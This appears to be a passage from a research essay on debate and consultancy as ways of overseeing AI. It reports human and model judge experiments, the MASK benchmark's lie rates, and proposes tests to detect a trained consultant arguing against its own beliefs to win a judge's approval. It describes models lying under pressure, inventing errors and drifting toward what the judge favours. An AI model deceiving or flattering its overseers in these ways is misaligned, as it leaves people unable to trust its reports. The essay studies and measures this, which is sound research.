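To test this, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and experts had checked which was correct.

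Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave new probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research, without help from other AI systems, they gave their final probabilities. Half the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up to check its answer. GPT-4 argued for its own answer but had not been trained to convince, so this was open consultancy as Kenton and colleagues use the term.

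GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the suggestions were right on 73% and those without on 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 20 minutes of research on each question, people did no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

The research even made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. If someone weighs evidence correctly, useful research should on average lower the log odds they assign to a wrong answer, but here the log odds rose. GPT-4 got only 12 of the questions wrong, so a few misleading ones could have had a large effect. But the participants' explanations also suggest a bias. When they found nothing against the answer, many took that as support for it. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

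The suggestions may have been too poor to help. Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But participants raised their confidence less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so they didn't follow it blindly.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting freely with GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. In another version, people also saw a short argument for each of the two answers. They were right 73% of the time, which is not clearly different from the model's accuracy.

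Deference can also make oversight look better than it is. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model did better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about exam questions and found that people who reached the right answer had written an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who didn't. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

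Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers to a set of two-answer questions and guesses the rest, which gives 70% accuracy. The model is right 75% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person follows the model only when they don't know the answer, they are right 85% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75), though they never catch a mistake by examining the model's argument. On harder questions, where the person knows none of the answers, their accuracy with the model falls to 75%. The reanalysis found no such pattern for questions about long stories, where the participants had no knowledge of their own.

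### People and models as judges

Most evidence on how judges respond comes from language models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro and colleagues, October 2026) compared these models with people and found that debate made people more accurate but consultancy did not.

The team wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. In a pair about supersonic passenger flights, the true statement was that the United States banned them in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, and the false one was that the country only funded exploratory research and gave up. Participants picked the statement they believed and rated their confidence. They then either read a three-round debate or questioned a single consultant for three rounds, and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 always argued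 for the side it was assigned.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 21% | 20% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4% | 23% |

Consultancy changed more people's minds than debate did, but it moved them from right answers to wrong ones about as often as the reverse. They became much more confident without becoming more accurate. Debate corrected about as many mistakes as consultancy and introduced far fewer. Final accuracy was 58% with debate and 49% with consultancy, but chance could explain that gap in groups of this size. How people changed their answers is stronger evidence for debate.

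Debate helped most where people started with a mistaken view of the whole topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while everyone else's rose from 62% to 70%. Combining judgements helped too. When the team grouped people who had read the same debate into threes, the majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after.

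Model judges gave much less consistent results. The table shows their accuracy when the team asked for their views without assigning them any beliefs.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
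| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84% to 77%. In other runs, the team instructed this judge to hold a true or a false view of each topic. Debate then strengthened whichever view it was given, while consultancy weakened both true and false views. When the judge was given a false view, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% after a consultancy.

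The comparison doesn't show that people are better judges in general. The models had probably seen the facts in training, so they could gain less accuracy from a debate and lose more to a good argument for the false statement. The people started near chance, like a judge who can't see the article. Carro and colleagues suggest debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The team's statements were also simple, and no outside experts had checked them.

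Weak judge models differ, so it is risky to generalise from one to another, or from models to people. Kenton and colleagues found that debate led weak model judges to reject many correct choices, but this problem might be smaller with people. Their finding that judges follow a consultant too readily seems more likely to hold for people, since consultancy raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy. It is also risky to generalise from the 2026 training experiments that took their rewards from model judges, because what an AI learns to argue for depends on the judge that rewards it.

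Carro and colleagues' human experiments also leave out the rule that tells a judge the most, which is to have the consultant argue for what it believes. They compared debate with a consultant whose side was assigned. They didn't report how often Claude Opus 4.5 picked the true statement on its own, but most of the weaker models in the table were right at least 85% of the time before any debate. If people had asked one of those models and accepted its answer, they would have done far better than the 58% they reached after a debate, as long as the model told them what it believed.

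## How to tell whether a trained consultant argues against its own beliefs

No published experiment appears to have trained a consultant that chooses its own side and then compared its choices with its beliefs, but three come close. Kenton and colleagues trained a model that chose its own answers, but they did not measure its beliefs. Carro and colleagues measured models' beliefs and let them pick a side, but did not train them. Wei and colleagues trained a prosecutor and questioned it about its claims, but they assigned it a side. Together, these teams used most of the methods needed for the missing experiment.

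### Finding out what a model believes

To find out what a model believes, researchers ask it the same question several times and in different words, because a single answer may be a guess or depend on the wording. If the answers change, they treat the model as having no settled belief.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to measure how often models lie. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives when it isn't pressured to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. Each of the 1,500 test cases concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. In separate conversations, the model answers three neutral questions about the fact, plus two indirect ones if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. Another language model then identifies which version of the fact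 each reply supports.

This gives separate scores for honesty, which compares what the model said under pressure with what it believes, and accuracy, which compares what it believes with the truth. A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it is honest but inaccurate. Ten well-known models of the time lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A consultant's record of correct answers is therefore a poor guide to its honesty.

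The indirect questions test whether the model uses its belief elsewhere. For the bile ducts, a researcher could ask whether a stone stuck in the cystic duct would normally stop bile from flowing from the liver to the gut. It would if the two ducts were the same, so a model that calls them the same but answers no probably believes they are separate.

Each method has its own blind spot.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
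|---|---|---|
| Repeating and rewording the question | Guesses, and answers that depend on phrasing | A false answer the model always gives |
| Asking outside the persuasive role | Falsehoods the model tells only to win | A habit of arguing that has spread to ordinary questions |
| Asking indirectly | A false answer the model doesn't use elsewhere | Beliefs whose consequences the model fails to work out |
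| Asking whether it lied | Lies the model will admit to | Lies it denies, or no longer recognises as lies |

Repetition doesn't remove all the guesses either. A model that picks at random between two answers will give the same answer five times in a row on one question in sixteen. Discarding inconsistent answers also removes questions the model is unsure about, where it may be most willing to switch sides.

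Ren and colleagues tried the last method on GPT-4o. After it replied, they sent a message that removed the pressure to lie and asked whether it had told the truth. Its answers matched the researchers' own labels in 84% of cases. A consultant trained with RL might do worse, since Wei and colleagues found that their prosecutor became less able to recognise claims it had invented.

MASK counts only explicit falsehoods, so it would miss a consultant that misleads the judge with accurate quotations. That limitation matters little if researchers only want to know which side the consultant picks. A bigger problem is that a consultant may change its mind while preparing its case. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offered the model new evidence, because these could change its belief and make an honest reply look like a lie. For the same reason, researchers should give the consultant the same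 material and reasoning time when they ask what it believes as when it chooses a side.

### The experiment in order

The test would have five steps:

1. Ask the consultant for its answer to each question, outside its role, and ask the judge before it hears any argument.
2. Select the questions on which the two disagree.
3. Train the consultant to convince the judge. It chooses its own side, and the judge's acceptance is its only reward.
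4. Record which side it chooses on the selected questions.
5. Measure its beliefs again, exactly as in the first step.

Researchers could measure the judge's lean the way Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments. They showed the judge both statements without any arguments and asked which was correct and how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

The second step is necessary because a sincere consultant and a flatterer make the same choice whenever the judge already agrees with the consultant. If the judge and the consultant disagree on a fifth of questions, the team needs 1,000 questions to find 200 useful ones. It should keep these for testing and train the consultant on other questions, because otherwise the consultant could memorise which answer the judge accepts on each.

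Training a second consultant for just as long, but with randomly assigned sides, would show how much beliefs drift when a consultant can't choose its side. If the second consultant's beliefs change as often as the first's, the freedom to choose probably did not cause the changes.

The model also needs to be large enough to have stable beliefs. Larger models passed Ren and colleagues' consistency checks more often. Experiments that train models to persuade have often used small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which may have too few stable beliefs for this test.

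### 200 questions on which the judge disagrees

Suppose a team runs this experiment and ends up with 200 two-answer questions on which the judge leans against the consultant's belief. Before training, the consultant argues for its belief on 190 of them. After training, it argues for its original belief on only 120. The team then measures the consultant's beliefs again and finds three outcomes.

| Outcome | Belief after training | Side it argues for | Questions |
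|---|---|---|---|
| Honest choice | Original answer | Original answer | 120 |
| Changed belief | The other answer | The other answer | 50 |
| Arguing against belief | Original answer | The other answer | 30 |

Without the second measurement, the team would conclude that the consultant argues against its belief on 80 questions, or 40%. If the team measured beliefs only after training, it would find 30 such questions, or 15%, and would not learn that 50 beliefs had changed.

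On all 80 questions where the consultant switched from its original belief, it switched to the answer the judge had favoured from the start. On these questions, an expert would seem to confirm the first guess of anyone who shares the judge's lean and trusts the consultant's choice.

On the 120 honest choices, that person learns what the consultant believes, though the consultant may be mistaken.

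A changed belief is harder to deal with because the consultant is sincere, so a test for lying won't detect the problem. Training may have taught the consultant to believe whatever the judge finds plausible, or it may have taught it to reason better. An answer key would show which happened. If the original belief was right on 40 of the 50 questions where the belief changed, training replaced 40 right answers with wrong ones and corrected only 10. Asking the consultant what it believes won't recover those 40 right answers, because it now believes the wrong ones.

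When the consultant argues against its belief, its choice is misleading but it retains its knowledge. A user could ask for its answer outside the persuasive role and distrust its choice when the two differ. This check would catch all 30 such cases but none of the 50 in which the consultant's belief changed.

How well the team can separate the last two outcomes depends on the accuracy of the second measurement. A consultant that has learned to defend the judge's favourite answer may also give that answer to a plain question, so some of the 50 "changed" beliefs may be cases where the consultant is still arguing against what it believes. Indirect questions could reveal a few of these cases. The team could also take a copy of the trained consultant, briefly reward it for correct answers on unrelated questions, and ask the original questions again. If it immediately returned to most of its original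 answers, it had probably held those beliefs throughout. Kenton and colleagues did something similar when they rewarded their critic for classifying solutions correctly and found an ability it had not shown in debates.

Measurement errors could also produce false contradictions. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 cases by hand, their labels matched those of their automatic method 86% of the time. At that rate, the two methods would disagree on about 27 of 200 questions, almost as many as the 30 contradictions in the example. The error should be smaller here, because a consultant that must name one of two sides is easier to classify than one that writes a press statement. The measurement before training found at most 10 contradictions, so error alone is unlikely to explain 30 unless training made the consultant's beliefs harder to measure.

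### A small bonus for the wrong answer

A consultant might stay honest after training only because it started out honest and the reward favored neither honesty nor dishonesty. In his discussion with Kenton, Roger suggested a stricter test that would rule this out. The developers add a small bonus, *e*, to the reward whenever the consultant argues for the wrong answer. The consultant then does best by arguing for the correct answer only if the judge accepts the correct answer more often than the wrong one, by a margin greater than *e*.

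Suppose the judge would accept the correct answer 72% of the time and the wrong one 54% of the time. With a bonus of 0.05, the wrong answer earns 0.59 on average, still less than 0.72. If the rates were 62% and 60%, the wrong answer would earn 0.65 and training would push the consultant towards it. If the rates were equal, any bonus would be enough. Repeating the experiment with larger bonuses would show on how many questions the judge favours the correct answer by a wide margin and on how many by a narrow one.

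The bonus also represents the private aims of the scheming consultant in *Open consultancy*, so varying its size would show how strong an aim training can override.

However, a small bonus needs a lot of training to have much effect, so a consultant's honesty after light training is weak evidence that it would stay honest after more. Suppose the consultant at first argues for the wrong answer to a tied question 5% of the time. Under the idealised training formula used earlier, a bonus of 0.05 raises that share to only 8% at a training strength of *k* = 10, but to 89% at *k* = 100.

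Roger's bonus depends on which side is correct, so it works as a test only when the consultant's belief is correct. When the consultant is mistaken, the bonus rewards it for arguing sincerely. To test whether the consultant would argue against its beliefs, the developers could instead pay the bonus for arguing against the belief they measured before training.

Kenton and colleagues ran a milder test by telling their proposer to give wrong answers. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer took about 20% of its training to learn to ignore the instruction. It was not penalised for ignoring it, whereas a consultant that turns down the bonus loses *e* every time, so their result doesn't show how large an advantage telling the truth has. They also told a critic to mislead the judge, and training did not stop the critic from inventing errors, because the judge believed it.

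### Eight arguments for each side

Roger's best-of-N test needs no training. The model writes eight arguments for each answer and submits the one the judge scores highest. The side that argument defends counts as the consultant's choice.

The model's beliefs can't change, so whenever it chooses an answer that differs from its belief, it is arguing against that belief. The method also has the model argue for both sides, so a convincing case for an answer it would never have chosen can still win.

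But the test in effect lets the consultant predict the judge perfectly, which Roger considers unrealistic. He expects uncertainty about the judge to keep the consultant honest, and the test removes that uncertainty.

In his noise model, with the same small advantage for the truth as in the earlier table, a consultant that can't foresee the noise always argues for the correct answer. If there are eight arguments for each answer and each argument has independent noise, the best of the sixteen supports the correct answer only about 59% of the time. If the eight arguments for an answer all share the same noise, for instance because the judge leans strongly toward one answer, the figure is 55.6%, the same as with one argument for each side.

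A consultant that passes this test would be reassuring, because it argued for what it believed even with perfect information about how the judge would score those sixteen arguments. Real training might still produce better arguments for the wrong answer than any of the eight tested. A consultant that fails might still turn out honest after real training.

### Measuring what the protocol rewards

The 2025 benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead measures the "agent score difference" (called *d* earlier). This is how much more a protocol rewards an AI for arguing for the true answer than for the false one, regardless of which answer the AI would choose.

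The agent score difference was proposed because judge accuracy can make a useless protocol look good. In the proposal's example, the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it completely. If the AI happens to be truthful, the judge is nearly always right, even though it provides no oversight. The agent score difference is log(1) − log(1) = 0, which correctly shows that the AI would score just as well by lying.

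The logarithm becomes infinite when the judge gives an answer zero probability, so in practice the team replaced it with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a probability. With the earlier probabilities of 0.8 for a truthful AI and 0.6 for a lying one, the scores are −2 × 0.2² = −0.08 and −2 × 0.4² = −0.32, a difference of 0.24.

Their experiment also compared more and less persuasive AIs. When the judge read one argument without asking questions, which is close to Roger's proposal, more persuasive AIs gained more from arguing for the truth, and the same was true in debate. There was no clear trend when the judge could question the consultant. These results give Roger some support, but they come from only five versions of the arguing AI, one judge and 100 school maths problems.

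The team could use the measure before training to predict what the consultant in the 200-question experiment will learn. They would replace the true and false answers with the believed answer and the other one, then calculate the difference for each question. Suppose the other answer earns more on 90 of the 200 questions. If 70 of the consultant's 80 departures fall among those 90, the reward explains most of them. If only 36 do, as expected by chance, the consultant may have picked up a general habit of agreeing with the judge.

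The prediction assumes that a model prompted to deceive argues about as well as one that has learned to deceive. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which also applies to most earlier debate experiments. The team should therefore repeat the measurement after training, with the trained consultant arguing both sides of each question. An answer that earned less reward at the start may earn more once the consultant has learned to defend it.
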